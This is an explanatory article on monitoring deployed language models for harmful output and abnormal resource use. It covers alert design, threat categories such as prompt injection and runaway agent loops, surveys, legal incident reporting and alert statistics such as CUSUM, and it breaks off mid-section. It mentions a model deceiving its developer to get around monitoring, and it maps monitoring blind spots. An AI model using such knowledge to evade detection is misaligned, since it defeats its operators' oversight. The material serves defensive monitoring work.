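# Monitoring deployed language models for harmful output and unusual resource use, and testing the alerts

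## What operators monitor and how an alert is raised

Monitoring a language model means collecting data on it while people use it, and analysing the data to find out whether it still behaves as its operator expects. Operators of ordinary web software have long measured latency (how long a user waits for a reply), the error rate, memory use and traffic. A language model needs these measurements too, but it can go wrong without affecting any of them. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot might reply in the usual time and return no errors while a growing share of its answers turn abusive over one afternoon. Or its answers might stay polite while a single account uses most of the month's computing budget overnight.

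Harmful output and unusual resource use are both AI-specific anomalies, meaning departures from normal in a model's output or actions, or in the computation behind them, that can occur while the servers look healthy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes silent failures. Besides its code, a machine-learning system's behaviour depends on the parameters the model learned in training, the data it receives and the software around it. A change in any of these can spoil the output without producing a software error. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), most organisations lack a reliable way to judge output quality in live use beyond error rates and latency.

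### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in **tokens**, each about a word or part of a word. **Inference** means running a trained model to produce output. Its cost rises with the number of tokens, so providers bill by the token. Many models also produce **reasoning tokens**, intermediate text written before the answer that users often don't see. An **agent** is a program in which the model chooses the next step, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, reads the results, and repeats the process.

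A **toxicity classifier** is a model that scores text, commonly between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be abusive, hateful or threatening. A **guardrail** is software that checks individual inputs or outputs against a rule and blocks, masks or rewrites those that break it. Many guardrails include a toxicity classifier. A **log** is a stored record of events. A **trace** joins the log entries for one request so that an engineer can see, in order, every model call and tool call the request led to.

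### One request through the monitoring chain

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: Define, Observe, Detect, Notify, Analyze and Respond. In the Define stage, before any request arrives, the operator chooses which **signals** to compute and a reference period whose values will count as normal. A signal is a number, drawn from logs or outputs, that an alert rule acts on. Its range in the reference period is the **baseline**.

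When a customer asks the shop's chatbot where a parcel is, the model calls an order-tracking tool, reads the result and writes an answer, while the application records these steps in a trace. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a common format from the open-source project OpenTelemetry, sets out what to record for each call to a model: the model requested and the model that replied, the numbers of input, output and cached tokens, the reason generation stopped, the conversation the call belonged to, and any error. *AI Trust OS* (2026) adds the agent that triggered the call, the document searches that came before it, and whether anything checked the output against a safety standard. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, would also keep the arguments passed to each tool and the verdicts of any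 safety detectors.

The OpenTelemetry format gives token counts the status "Recommended", but the text of prompts and answers is "Opt-In", with a warning that it probably contains personal data. An operator who accepts the defaults will therefore record the number of tokens in an abusive answer but not the text needed to detect the abuse. The application can instead score each answer for toxicity immediately and store only the score, for which OpenTelemetry has standard fields. However, the operator cannot rescore discarded text when a better classifier becomes available.

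An operator can learn very little from the toxicity score of one answer about a parcel, so detection uses many answers together. Suppose the software takes the latest 5,000 answers and computes the **flagged rate**, the share that the classifier marks as toxic. This rate stayed between 0.2% and 0.6% in the reference fortnight. The software raises an alert when the rate exceeds 1%, so today's rate of 1.4% triggers one. The right number of answers and the right limit depend on the classifier's mistakes and on how many false alarms the staff will tolerate. The choice of baseline matters just as much, because the rule treats any fault already present in the reference fortnight as normal.

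Naveed and colleagues distinguish alerts, which the software pushes to a person, from dashboards and reports, which a person must remember to open. The difference matters if a chatbot becomes abusive at three in the morning, when nobody may be looking at a dashboard. Fifteen of their 94 sources report badly set thresholds and the resulting alert fatigue, in which engineers see so many pointless alerts that they stop reacting.

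Next, the engineer on duty opens the traces and reads a sample of the flagged answers. The cause may be a change in the model, in the instructions that the shop puts before every conversation, or in what customers write. For example, customers may swear about a late delivery before Christmas, and the chatbot may quote them. Software does most of the detecting and alerting in the systems that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, but people still do most of the investigating. The most common difficulty reported in their sources is finding the component at fault, with 31 cases.

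In the last step, the operator responds to the alert and may go back to the previous model version, disable a tool or restrict what the chatbot can do. Runaway costs can justify an automatic control, because the spending continues while a person reads the alert. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list token budgets, quotas on tool calls, timeouts and circuit breakers, which cut off a component that keeps failing. Naveed and colleagues count something as a response only if it changes the system or starts such a change, so an alert that nobody acts on does not qualify. They also found little evidence on how well any of this works. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine include a test in live production.

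### Blocking a bad answer and noticing more of them

A guardrail handles answers one at a time, and it can keep working well while the model behind it gets worse. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, 50 of them toxic, and its guardrail stops 80% of the toxic ones. Ten toxic answers then reach customers each day. If a bad update raises the number of toxic answers to 200 a day, the guardrail still stops 80% of them, but 40 now reach customers.

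To notice this, an operator has to count the blocks and compare the count with last week's. The **toxicity rate**, the true share of toxic outputs, has gone from 0.5% to 2%. An operator who scores only the answers that customers received sees a rise from 10 to 40 cases, which takes longer to tell from chance than the rise from 50 to 200 among all outputs. If the same update also brought in a stricter guardrail, the number reaching customers might not rise at all, and this operator would not notice that the model had got worse until the guardrail missed something serious.

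An alert on the rate of abusive answers fires only after some customers have read the abuse. The time between the start of a problem and the alert is the **detection delay**. Operators who care about both individual answers and the trend need both a guardrail and a rate alert, and they can calculate the rate from the guardrail's log with little extra work.

### Signals and their blind spots

The simplest way to sort the signals operators monitor is into the model's output and the resources used to produce it. Other groupings are possible, and NIST, the US standards institute, has its own monitoring categories.

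The toxicity score is the most direct signal of harmful output. It can miss insults in a language or style that the classifier's training data lacked, and it does not detect false statements that are politely worded. A count of high scores is a better basis for an alert than the mean, because the mean can hide a small group of very toxic answers. If 1% of answers jump from a score of 0.02 to 0.95, the mean over all answers rises only from 0.02 to about 0.03.

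The refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines, is harder to interpret. A fall may mean that the model has become too compliant or, equally, that users have stopped asking for forbidden things. A steady rate can hide a rise in bad requests if the model is refusing a smaller share of them. Answer length is easy to record and doesn't require storing any text. A sudden change in length can indicate that the model has changed or is repeating itself, especially if more answers are cut off at the length limit. Answer length doesn't help detect abusive replies that are as long as polite ones.

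To monitor resource use, operators start with what the servers can measure. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) lists two measurements specific to language models, the time to the first token and the number of tokens generated per second. Both describe the speed of the service, which can be excellent even when someone is using a stolen account.

Operators can detect oversized documents and long conversation histories by counting input tokens, but they also need to count requests to detect a flood of small ones. Counting output tokens reveals long generations, provided the count includes reasoning tokens, which can far outnumber the tokens in the visible answer. Microsoft's *ResponseUsageOutputTokensDetails interface* defines a separate field for reasoning tokens. A reply on OpenAI's user forum, in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example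 of a 300-token answer that took 3,000 reasoning tokens to produce, so the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens.

Some interfaces have omitted the reasoning token count. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a user posted a usage record with 15 input tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175, which leaves 142 tokens that no other field accounts for. This is one user's report about one interface, but operators can easily check for the same gap by adding up the parts and comparing the sum with the total.

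Agents need separate monitoring signals. The number of tool calls per request can reveal an agent that starts hundreds of searches, but not one that makes a single very resource-intensive call. Loop depth is the number of rounds an agent has completed on a task. It matters because an agent can repeat steps indefinitely without signaling failure, as Vinay (2025) explains in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*. The problem shows up indirectly, as a timeout or an unexplained standstill. Loop depth alone cannot distinguish a stuck agent from one doing a long job, so it helps to record whether the steps repeat.

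Operators can monitor cost per account to detect unusual spending. OpenAI supplies usage records with the number of requests, input tokens and output tokens for each period, and customers can group them by API key (the password-like code a program uses to identify itself). These records are enough to spot an account that spent the month's budget overnight. They do not show whether usage rose because someone stole a key or because a customer's business grew. If a whole department shares a key, one runaway program can also be hard to notice among fifty normal ones.

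Falling costs are also worth checking. Vinay says operators who save money by cutting inputs short, falling back on weaker models or reusing stored answers too freely can make answers less accurate without setting off any alert, and argues that users notice long before monitoring detects the problem. Vinay offers this as a judgement, without measurements, but it is plausible because the cost chart would be showing an improvement.

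### The monitoring scheme of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller plan of what to log in their position paper, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. They argue that operators should expect attacks and failures as a matter of course and monitor the whole application for them, much as corporate security teams monitor office computers. They consider guardrails insufficient because guardrails inspect single inputs, outputs or sequences of actions and cannot detect a problem that spans several stages of the work. They measure neither a detection rate (the share of real or staged problems for which an alert fires) nor a false alarm rate, and the thresholds they mention are examples. The scheme is best read as a checklist of evidence worth keeping. A red team, people with permission to attack the system, would need to test whether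 an alert built on that evidence fires.

The scheme follows a request through eight stages:

1. The user sends a prompt.
2. The client, the program that coordinates the work, asks which tools are available.
3. The client passes the prompt and the tool list to the model, which may also draw on document stores or on memory from earlier sessions (stage 3*).
4. The model returns an intermediate response or a plan for using tools.
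5. The client runs the tools and gathers the results.
6. The client assembles a final prompt.
7. The model writes the final response.
8. The client delivers it to the user.

Runaway loops arise in stages 3 to 5, which can repeat. Zhang and colleagues then list the entry points for each of fourteen categories of threat, the stages where the threat appears and the log entries that could reveal it. They took the categories from a Singapore technical reference that was still in preparation. A document with the same title, the Information Technology Standards Committee's *Cybersecurity practices for large language model applications* (2026), has since been published.

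| Threat category | What happens | Some of the evidence to log |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Untrusted text overrides the operator's instructions | Command-like phrases in prompts; source and hash of each retrieved document; tool results in an unexpected format |
| Adversarial inputs | Crafted input slips past safety checks | Tokens per character; invisible characters; distance from ordinary queries |
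| Response manipulation | Outputs shift step by step over many turns | Safety score at each turn; changes to stored memory |
| Denial of service or unbounded loops | Requests or loops eat up computation | Tokens per request; step counts; tool calls per prompt; cache hit rate |
| Live data poisoning | False feedback or documents bias the system | Rate and origin of feedback; changes to the document index |
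| Live model poisoning | An intruder alters the deployed model | Signatures and checksums of model files; registry changes |
| Sensitive data leakage | Private data appear in outputs or logs | Results of scans for personal data; access decisions for each document |
| Cross-context disclosure | One customer's data reach another | Cache hits with mismatched customer identifiers; planted marker strings in the wrong output |
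| Memorisation leakage | Outputs expose training data | Requests for token probabilities; long runs of near-identical prompts |
| Model theft | Someone copies the model | Query volume and bursts; large outgoing transfers |
| Watermark removal | Marks of AI origin disappear | Watermark score before and after delivery; missing origin data |
| Model drift | Behaviour changes over time | Shift in inputs; index versions; configuration changes |
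| Misinformation | False content goes out or spreads | Validity of citations; share of low-trust sources |
| Misuse | People use the application for forbidden ends | Variants of refused requests; odd tool arguments; actions without approval |

The fourteen do not include a rising toxicity rate. The closest evidence is a turn-by-turn safety score for a single conversation, listed under response manipulation, and a comparison of user satisfaction with policy compliance, listed under model drift. An operator worried mainly about abusive answers would have to add the flagged rate.

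Zhang and colleagues concede that reading every context with another language model would slow the application down, so they propose fixed checks that take little compute throughout, using a model only for risky or ambiguous cases. They also point out that a legitimate complicated instruction may look just like an attack, and that proper audit logging is not feasible for outsiders without access to a closed system's internals.

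**Denial of service.** This entry covers attacks that make a service slow or unavailable. It also covers requests or loops that use computation or money without an effective limit, which OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, calls unbounded consumption. Zhang and colleagues describe four forms.

When *oversized requests* arrive, operators see more refused or failed connections at the system's entry point, typical request sizes rising from kilobytes to megabytes, and text taking longer to convert into tokens. To detect *unbounded loops*, they count the agent's steps, keep a running total of tokens (an example warning level is 100,000 in one request), and check whether the agent keeps planning the same tool call. For *tool-call storms*, they track the number of tool calls that one prompt triggers, the time and cost of the most expensive tools, and the length of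 the queue waiting to run. In a *cache bypass*, requests that should have reused a stored result force a fresh computation. The share of requests served from the cache drops sharply (from 40% to 2% in the paper's example), and near-duplicate prompts multiply.

Only the oversized requests are sure to show up on an ordinary server chart. A loop on one account may fit within a large service's capacity and appear only in token counts and on the bill. Fixed token limits can flag legitimate work, since a coding agent may use more than 100,000 tokens on a normal task. A better signal, which Zhang and colleagues list under cache bypass, is a user whose cost rises well above the baseline without a matching rise in completed tasks. This separates waste from heavy use, but only if the application records completed tasks, which many chatbots don't.

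**Model drift.** In statistics, drift is a lasting change in the distribution of inputs, outputs or scores relative to the baseline. Zhang and colleagues use "model drift" more broadly, for any gradual or deliberately induced change in behaviour that makes an agent less accurate or less compliant with policy. They trace it to three sources.

Inputs can change naturally, as after a product launch, or because someone is steering them. One measure of change the paper proposes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P\|Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the share of inputs of type $i$ in the baseline and $p_i$ is the share now. Suppose 50% of the shop's questions used to be about bills, 40% about deliveries and 10% about complaints, and this week the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. The divergence is about 0.18, whereas an unchanged mix would give 0. The paper applies the measure to clusters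 of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, but the arithmetic is the same. A product launch and an attack could both produce 0.18, so operators can't tell from the divergence alone why the inputs changed or whether the change is harmful.

Systems that learn from user ratings can also drift because of that feedback. Their logs should record the reward given to each kind of action. The warning sign is user satisfaction and policy breaches rising together.

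The remaining changes happen around the model, when the operator refreshes the document index or edits the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), or when the vendor releases a new version. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging index versions and refresh times, recording approval for each configuration change, and raising an immediate alert if, say, 80% of retrieved material suddenly comes from new or unverified sources. They also recommend keeping a "fingerprint" of every outside model so that the operator can tell when the vendor has changed it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses at which ten providers serve their models, over more than four months. The method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to a single token of its reply. It detected 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, with nine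 among the 14 endpoints of one provider, Fireworks, and none among OpenAI's 19. A shift in probabilities doesn't show whether the answers got worse, so an operator who saw one would still have to score a sample of outputs.

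## What practitioners and official guidance report

Zhang and colleagues describe what an operator could log. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers to find out what makes monitoring difficult in practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The workshops included 33 people from federal agencies, 26 invited experts from universities, companies and civil society, and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the study gives a total of more than 250, about 200 of them from outside government. The staff began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly by comparing their own ideas with categories that three language models generated from the papers' abstracts. After participants criticised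 the draft, two reviewers sorted the workshop comments under the revised headings. Excerpts from the literature went under the same headings.

Small workshops are a reasonable way to discover which problems exist, but they can't show how common those problems are. The organisers invited people who already knew about monitoring, so organisations that do none were probably missing. Nobody recorded the sessions, and the quotations come from notes.

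### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. A rise in toxic answers and abnormal use of computation each fall under several of them. The categories in the table below come from the study, and the examples apply them to the shop's chatbot.

| Category | What operators measure | Possible sign of more toxic answers | Possible sign of abnormal compute use |
|---|---|---|---|
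| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The flagged rate leaves its baseline | An agent repeats steps without finishing its task |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Usually none | Queues lengthen and token use rises |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Customers complain | Customers tire of waiting and resend requests |
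| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Someone is steering the chatbot into abuse | Someone is using a stolen key |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Answers break the shop's content policy | An account breaks the provider's terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | One group of customers receives most of the abuse | Usually none |

If each category belongs to a different team, all of them can miss an anomaly. When a key is stolen, the finance team might notice only a high bill and the operations team might see only ordinary traffic, while the security team sees nothing. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 30 of the 94 sources report unclear responsibilities, divided ownership or missing skills, almost as many as report trouble finding the faulty component.

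The NIST study collected relatively few workshop comments and literature excerpts about operational monitoring, which includes most signals of compute use. It lists only two problems specific to this kind of monitoring: scattered logs, and indirect costs, such as human labour, that don't appear on a computing bill. The study therefore covers the difficulties of monitoring output better than those of monitoring resource use.

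### Why alerts are hard to set up and act on

An alert rule needs a baseline and a limit, and the workshop participants had no agreed way to choose either. They asked whether anyone had established baselines, and they wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. General standards are hard to write because the same measurement can mean different things in different applications. A flagged rate of 1% would be alarming in a tutor for children but unremarkable in a tool that summarises abusive posts for moderators. One participant complained that each application computed its metrics differently, which prevented the organisation from building a shared monitoring platform.

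Operators also lack ground truth, meaning reliable labels for which answers were toxic, so they can't tell how far the share of answers flagged is from the share that are toxic. Rao and colleagues cite research by Dolin and colleagues, who found that such labels often arrive late, are expensive or never arrive. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues adds that a corrective action can itself remove the label. For example, when a guardrail blocks an answer, no customer reads it, so nobody complains and the operator may never learn whether the block was right. Customer surveys are a poor substitute because, according to one workshop participant, most people ignore pop-up questions and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

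Some of the evidence may be scattered, because a single request can pass through several servers and outside services, each with its own log. A runaway task's resource use might then look modest in every log until someone adds them up. In systems with many agents, communication delays make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at the same instant. Some AI use does not appear in the company's logs at all, because employees use their personal accounts.

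Privacy limits what operators can keep and share. Tamkin and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's Clio tool for studying how people use its models, write that summaries of many conversations protect users but can hide details an investigator needs. Removing names may not be enough, since timestamps and a record of activities can help an outsider identify someone. A company may also have promised its business customers not to share their data, which can prevent it from sending logs to the model provider, who might be able to explain a fault.

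Participants also thought comprehensive monitoring was expensive, especially for long agent tasks and wherever a person has to review the results. One said companies have little reason to build it unless customers will pay for it. Operators therefore have a practical reason to start with token counts, which are cheap to collect, and to score only a sample of the answers.

Even when an alert is correct, nobody may act on it. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and others asked who was responsible for fixing incidents and who had the power to act. These comments matter for alert tests, which stage an event to check the monitoring, because an alert that reaches the right person achieves little if that person has no authority to disable a tool or suspend an account.

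### How many organisations monitor

Survey estimates of how common monitoring is depend heavily on whom the researchers asked and what they counted. The broadest academic survey covered here is *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025). Of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 77% said they monitored systems in production: 47% used automated techniques, 19% did it by hand, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined these. The researchers recruited 63 participants through social media and direct messages and 28 through a paid service. More than a third lived in Pakistan, so the sample doesn't represent the whole industry.

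An earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which the newer survey cites, found that most models in production were not monitored. The two results may be compatible, because a practitioner who monitors one of ten models can truthfully answer yes in the newer survey while the other nine are unmonitored.

Both surveys cover machine learning in general. Participants in the 2025 survey said they often monitored generative AI by hand because suitable automated tools were hard to find. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites earlier research in which many teams had only basic health checks for their language models.

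*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use. Only 31 respondents with deployed agents answered the question about evaluation methods, which let them choose more than one. Of these, 74% relied on people to check the output, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. The gap between model judges and fixed rules is about three respondents. The question also covered checks made during development, so the figures don't measure how many teams monitor live output. Companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Intel supported the research with gifts.

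An employee who approves an agent's actions one at a time can, like a guardrail, miss a rising rate of bad actions unless someone counts the rejections. The interviewed teams that used model judges had a more useful arrangement, pairing the judges with human review. Some sent low-confidence answers to experts and also had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones, which can show how often the judge is wrong when its confidence is high.

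Pan and colleagues also found that 68% of deployed agents took at most about ten steps before a person intervened, which limits runaway loops even without an alert. They collected their data between April and November 2025, and such limits may become less common as agents take on longer work.

Companies that sell monitoring software report a larger gap. Dimensional Research's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026* (2025), sponsored by the software company Elastic, surveyed more than 500 IT decision-makers, according to Elastic. In the results Elastic published, 85% planned to monitor their language-model applications, but only 8% had finished setting this up, while another 36% were working on it and 41% had not started. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring for data and AI systems, found that 62% of leaders relied mainly on human review before release, 25% used automated monitoring or guardrails,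 and 19% had no consistent method. Both companies benefit if readers conclude that they need more software, but the low completion rate is consistent with the setup problems that practitioners described to university researchers.

### How many organisations watch their spending

Far more organisations seem to watch what AI costs. In the Linux Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026), 98% of 1,192 respondents managed AI spending, up from 31% two years before. FinOps is the practice of managing an organisation's spending on cloud computing and other technology, so the survey reached people whose job is to watch such costs. The 98% may also include plans, because slides from the FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps Keynote* (2026) show that the survey asked about spending that teams manage today and in the next 12 months.

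Managing spending can mean anything from reading a monthly invoice to cutting off an account within minutes. The survey results don't include the number of teams that have an alert on tokens or cost per account.

The market research company IDC (2026) reported that 61% of organisations it surveyed in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa exceeded their 2025 budget for cloud AI. The overrun was below 15% for 83% of these organisations, so about one in ten of all those surveyed overran by 15% or more. IDC takes the small size of most overruns as evidence that early controls help. That may be right, but the figures don't show whether organisations with controls overspent less than those without, or how much of the overspending came from abnormal use rather than unbudgeted growth.

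### Legal duties to monitor and report

The main AI laws cover fewer companies and more serious events than the monitoring described so far. The most explicit monitoring duty is in Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. They usually have up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, and less time for deaths and the most widespread cases. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so providers need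 to check the date in the amended text.

Three American state laws concern developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after someone steals or alters a model or its developer loses control of it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

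New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

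Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 Office of Management and Budget memorandum, M-25-21, for the separate continuous monitoring requirements that apply to US federal agencies.

A rude chatbot or a large usage bill at a shop would not trigger California's reporting deadline, and would trigger the EU's only if the system were high-risk and the harm serious. Both deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, so a company whose monitoring misses one has nothing to report. Neither set of reporting rules requires a company to prove that an alert fires when a problem occurs. An auditor in Illinois could ask for an alert test, but the duty to hire an auditor does not itself require a test.

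### Whether monitoring finds problems

In the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues, about three quarters of participants who monitored their systems reported problems in production, compared with about half of those who didn't. Of all participants, 58% monitored and had met problems, 19% monitored and had met none, 10% had met problems without monitoring, and 11% had neither monitoring nor problems. The difference hints that monitoring helps, since it may have revealed faults that the other teams missed. It is just as possible that teams start monitoring after something goes wrong, or that larger systems have both more faults and more monitoring.

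Participants also estimated how long they took to identify and fix a problem. The most common answer, from 44%, was one to two days, and about 40% needed three days or more. These estimates combine detection and repair, so they don't show how long detection alone took. They also exclude problems that nobody noticed. Monte Carlo says 61% of its respondents reported data incidents in which the monitored metrics had looked normal. That figure comes from a vendor and covers data systems as well as agents, but it suggests that a team's own list of incidents is incomplete.

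Vendors' evidence for their products is weaker still. In the 2026 review, 42 of the 45 sources without a formal evaluation come from outside the academic literature, mainly from tool websites. Coralogix says that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise reports monitoring over 10 billion model outputs. Neither figure measures how many real problems the software caught or how many false alarms it raised. Eight of the nine evaluations in live production come from academic publications, and the review found that evidence on generative AI consists largely of vendors' claims. To measure a detection rate, researchers need known problems, either from labelled data or because they caused the problems themselves.

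## The statistics of raising an alarm

Participants in NIST's workshops had no agreed way to set an alert threshold. Statisticians have worked on much the same problem since the 1920s, when factories began charting samples of their products, and most of what they learned applies to chatbots. Operators must still decide how many false alarms to tolerate, but they can then use these statistical methods to calculate the resulting detection delay, which can be weeks for rare kinds of harm.

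### Why a flagged rate is not a toxicity rate

A toxicity classifier can miss toxic outputs and can flag harmless ones, so it takes two numbers to describe how good it is. Its **sensitivity**, Se, is the share of toxic outputs that it flags. Its **specificity**, Sp, is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves alone. If $p$ is the toxicity rate, the flagged rate $f$ is

$$f = \mathrm{Se}\,p + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p).$$

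In an invented example, a chatbot gives 20,000 answers a day, and 0.1% of them are toxic. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. Each day the classifier catches 16 of the 20 toxic answers and wrongly flags about 200 of the 19,980 harmless ones. It therefore flags 1.079% of all answers, more than ten times the toxicity rate, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. If toxicity doubles to 0.2%, the flagged rate rises only to 1.158%, an increase from about 216 flags a day to 232.

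Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with screening tests for disease. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. Collecting the terms in $p$ turns the formula above into $f = (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\,p + (1-\mathrm{Sp})$, and solving for $p$ gives

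$$p = \frac{f + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}.$$

For the chatbot's higher flagged rate, the correction gives (0.01158 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 0.002, which is right. It works whenever Se + Sp is greater than 1, which only requires the classifier to do better than guessing.

Nobody knows Se and Sp exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from a sample labelled by people, then calculates a confidence interval for the true rate that allows for chance in both the labelled and unlabelled data. In simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled items, these 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals built on the raw score almost never did.

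Those simulations covered true rates from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A toxicity rate of 0.1% is much harder to estimate. Suppose people label 1,000 harmless answers from the chatbot and find that the classifier wrongly flagged ten. That puts the specificity at 99%, give or take about 0.6 percentage points. But even a tenth of a point matters. If the classifier flags 1.158% of answers, a specificity of 99.1% implies that 0.33% of answers are toxic, while 98.9% implies 0.07%. The operator would need about 61,000 labelled harmless answers to know the specificity to within 0.08 points, which is how far the doubling moves the flagged rate.

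The corrected rate can be negative. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where the specificity estimate for one film catalogue rested on three labels and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero, which for its judge happens whenever the flagged rate is under 3.2%. If an operator does the same, a zero means that the behaviour is too rare to distinguish from the classifier's mistakes.

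Low sensitivity causes a different failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined agents that handle transactions for real users, and its judge found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one part of the study, the judge flagged nothing. No correction can recover a defect rate from a judge that flags nothing, so a count of zero from it is not evidence that the agents are behaving well.

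### How many outputs a comparison needs

An operator can detect a change without knowing the true toxicity rate, by comparing the flagged rate in two periods. The usual formula for the number of outputs needed in each period is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,f_1(1-f_1) + f_2(1-f_2)\,]}{(f_2 - f_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm in one of twenty comparisons where nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to a detection rate of 80%. To distinguish the chatbot's 1.079% from 1.158%, the operator needs about 278,000 outputs per period, which means comparing one fortnight with the next. If the classifier never flagged a harmless answer, about 29,000 outputs per period would be enough, or a day and a half of traffic.

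False flags are therefore the main reason so many outputs are needed. A classifier that caught every toxic answer but kept its specificity of 0.99 would still need about 182,000 outputs per period. If the operator instead raised the score at which an answer counts as toxic, so that sensitivity dropped to 0.50 and specificity rose to 0.999, about 110,000 outputs would be enough, even though the classifier would miss half of the toxic answers. A cut-off chosen for blocking single responses may thus work poorly for following the trend, and an operator who stores the scores can use a different cut-off for each purpose.

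Months of stable data also help, because they can establish the old flagged rate almost exactly. Then only the new period adds uncertainty, and it needs about 137,000 outputs, or a week of traffic.

### Why daily checks inflate false alarms

The 5% in that calculation applies to a single comparison on a date chosen in advance, but someone monitoring a chatbot checks it every day. Testing each new day separately at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year on a chatbot that never changed. Testing twenty signals this way would produce about one false alarm a day.

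Retesting all the accumulated data each morning doesn't solve the problem. Companies that run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a website on live visitors, call this peeking. Spotify's *What is a Peeking Problem?* puts the false alarm rate at around 14% when a test with a nominal 5% rate is run five times. In the worked example in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, testing after every observation raised the rate to 26.1%. Unlike an experiment, monitoring has no planned end, so an ordinary test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm even if the distribution of the data never changes.

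Statisticians therefore describe false alarms from a rule that runs indefinitely by the **average run length**, the average time until an alarm when nothing is wrong. A common rule alerts only when a day's value is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. The standard deviation measures ordinary day-to-day variation, which for the chatbot is about 14.6 flags around an average of 216, so the upper limit is about 260 flags. The rule gives a false alarm roughly once a year, but after toxicity doubles, an average day has only 232 flags, well below the upper limit.

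### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

No single day after the doubling looks alarming, but too many days in a row are a little high. The cumulative sum rule, or **CUSUM**, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up these small excesses. For a rise, it is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \quad \text{with an alarm when } S_t > h.$$

Here $x_t$ is how far day $t$ lies above the baseline average, in standard deviations, and $S$ starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance $k$ each day keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. It is usually half the rise that the operator wants to detect, so $k = 0.5$ suits a rise of one standard deviation. The zero in the formula stops $S$ from going negative in a quiet month and hiding a later rise.

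Suppose the classifier flags 230, 238, 210 and 241 answers on four successive days. The excesses are 0.97, 1.52, −0.40 and 1.72 standard deviations, and $S$ takes the values 0.47, 1.49, 0.59 and 1.82. There is no alarm yet because $S$ is still below $h = 5$. After toxicity doubles, the average excess is 1.08, so $S$ climbs by about 0.58 a day and passes 5 in a little over a week.

Standard tables confirm the estimate. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average delays below for versions of both rules that react to falls as well as rises. The toxicity rates are approximate equivalents of each rise for the illustrative chatbot.

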